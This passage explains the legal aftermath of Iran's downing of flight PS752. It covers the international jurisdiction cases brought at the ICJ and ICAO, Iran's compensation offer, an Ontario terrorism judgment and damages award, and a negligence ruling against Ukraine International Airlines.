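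Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing two cases against Iran. The case at the International Court of Justice concerns the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aircraft. The case before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, concerns a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The Council rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran then appealed to the court, and the Council's proceedings paused, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*. The four countries filed their reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026, as Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported. These steps concern who may hear the cases and do not decide whether an honest mistake would excuse Iran.

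Compensation has been decided separately from criminal guilt. DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023) reports that Iran offered each bereaved family $150,000. In 2021 an Ontario court called the shootdown an act of terrorism in proceedings that Iran did not attend, and it later awarded more than 107 million Canadian dollars to the families of six victims. Iran rejects that judgment, so the families may never collect the money. Another Ontario ruling, upheld in August 2025, found Ukraine International Airlines negligent for letting the flight leave Tehran that morning. The airline must compensate the families in full, although it had no part in the decision to fire.
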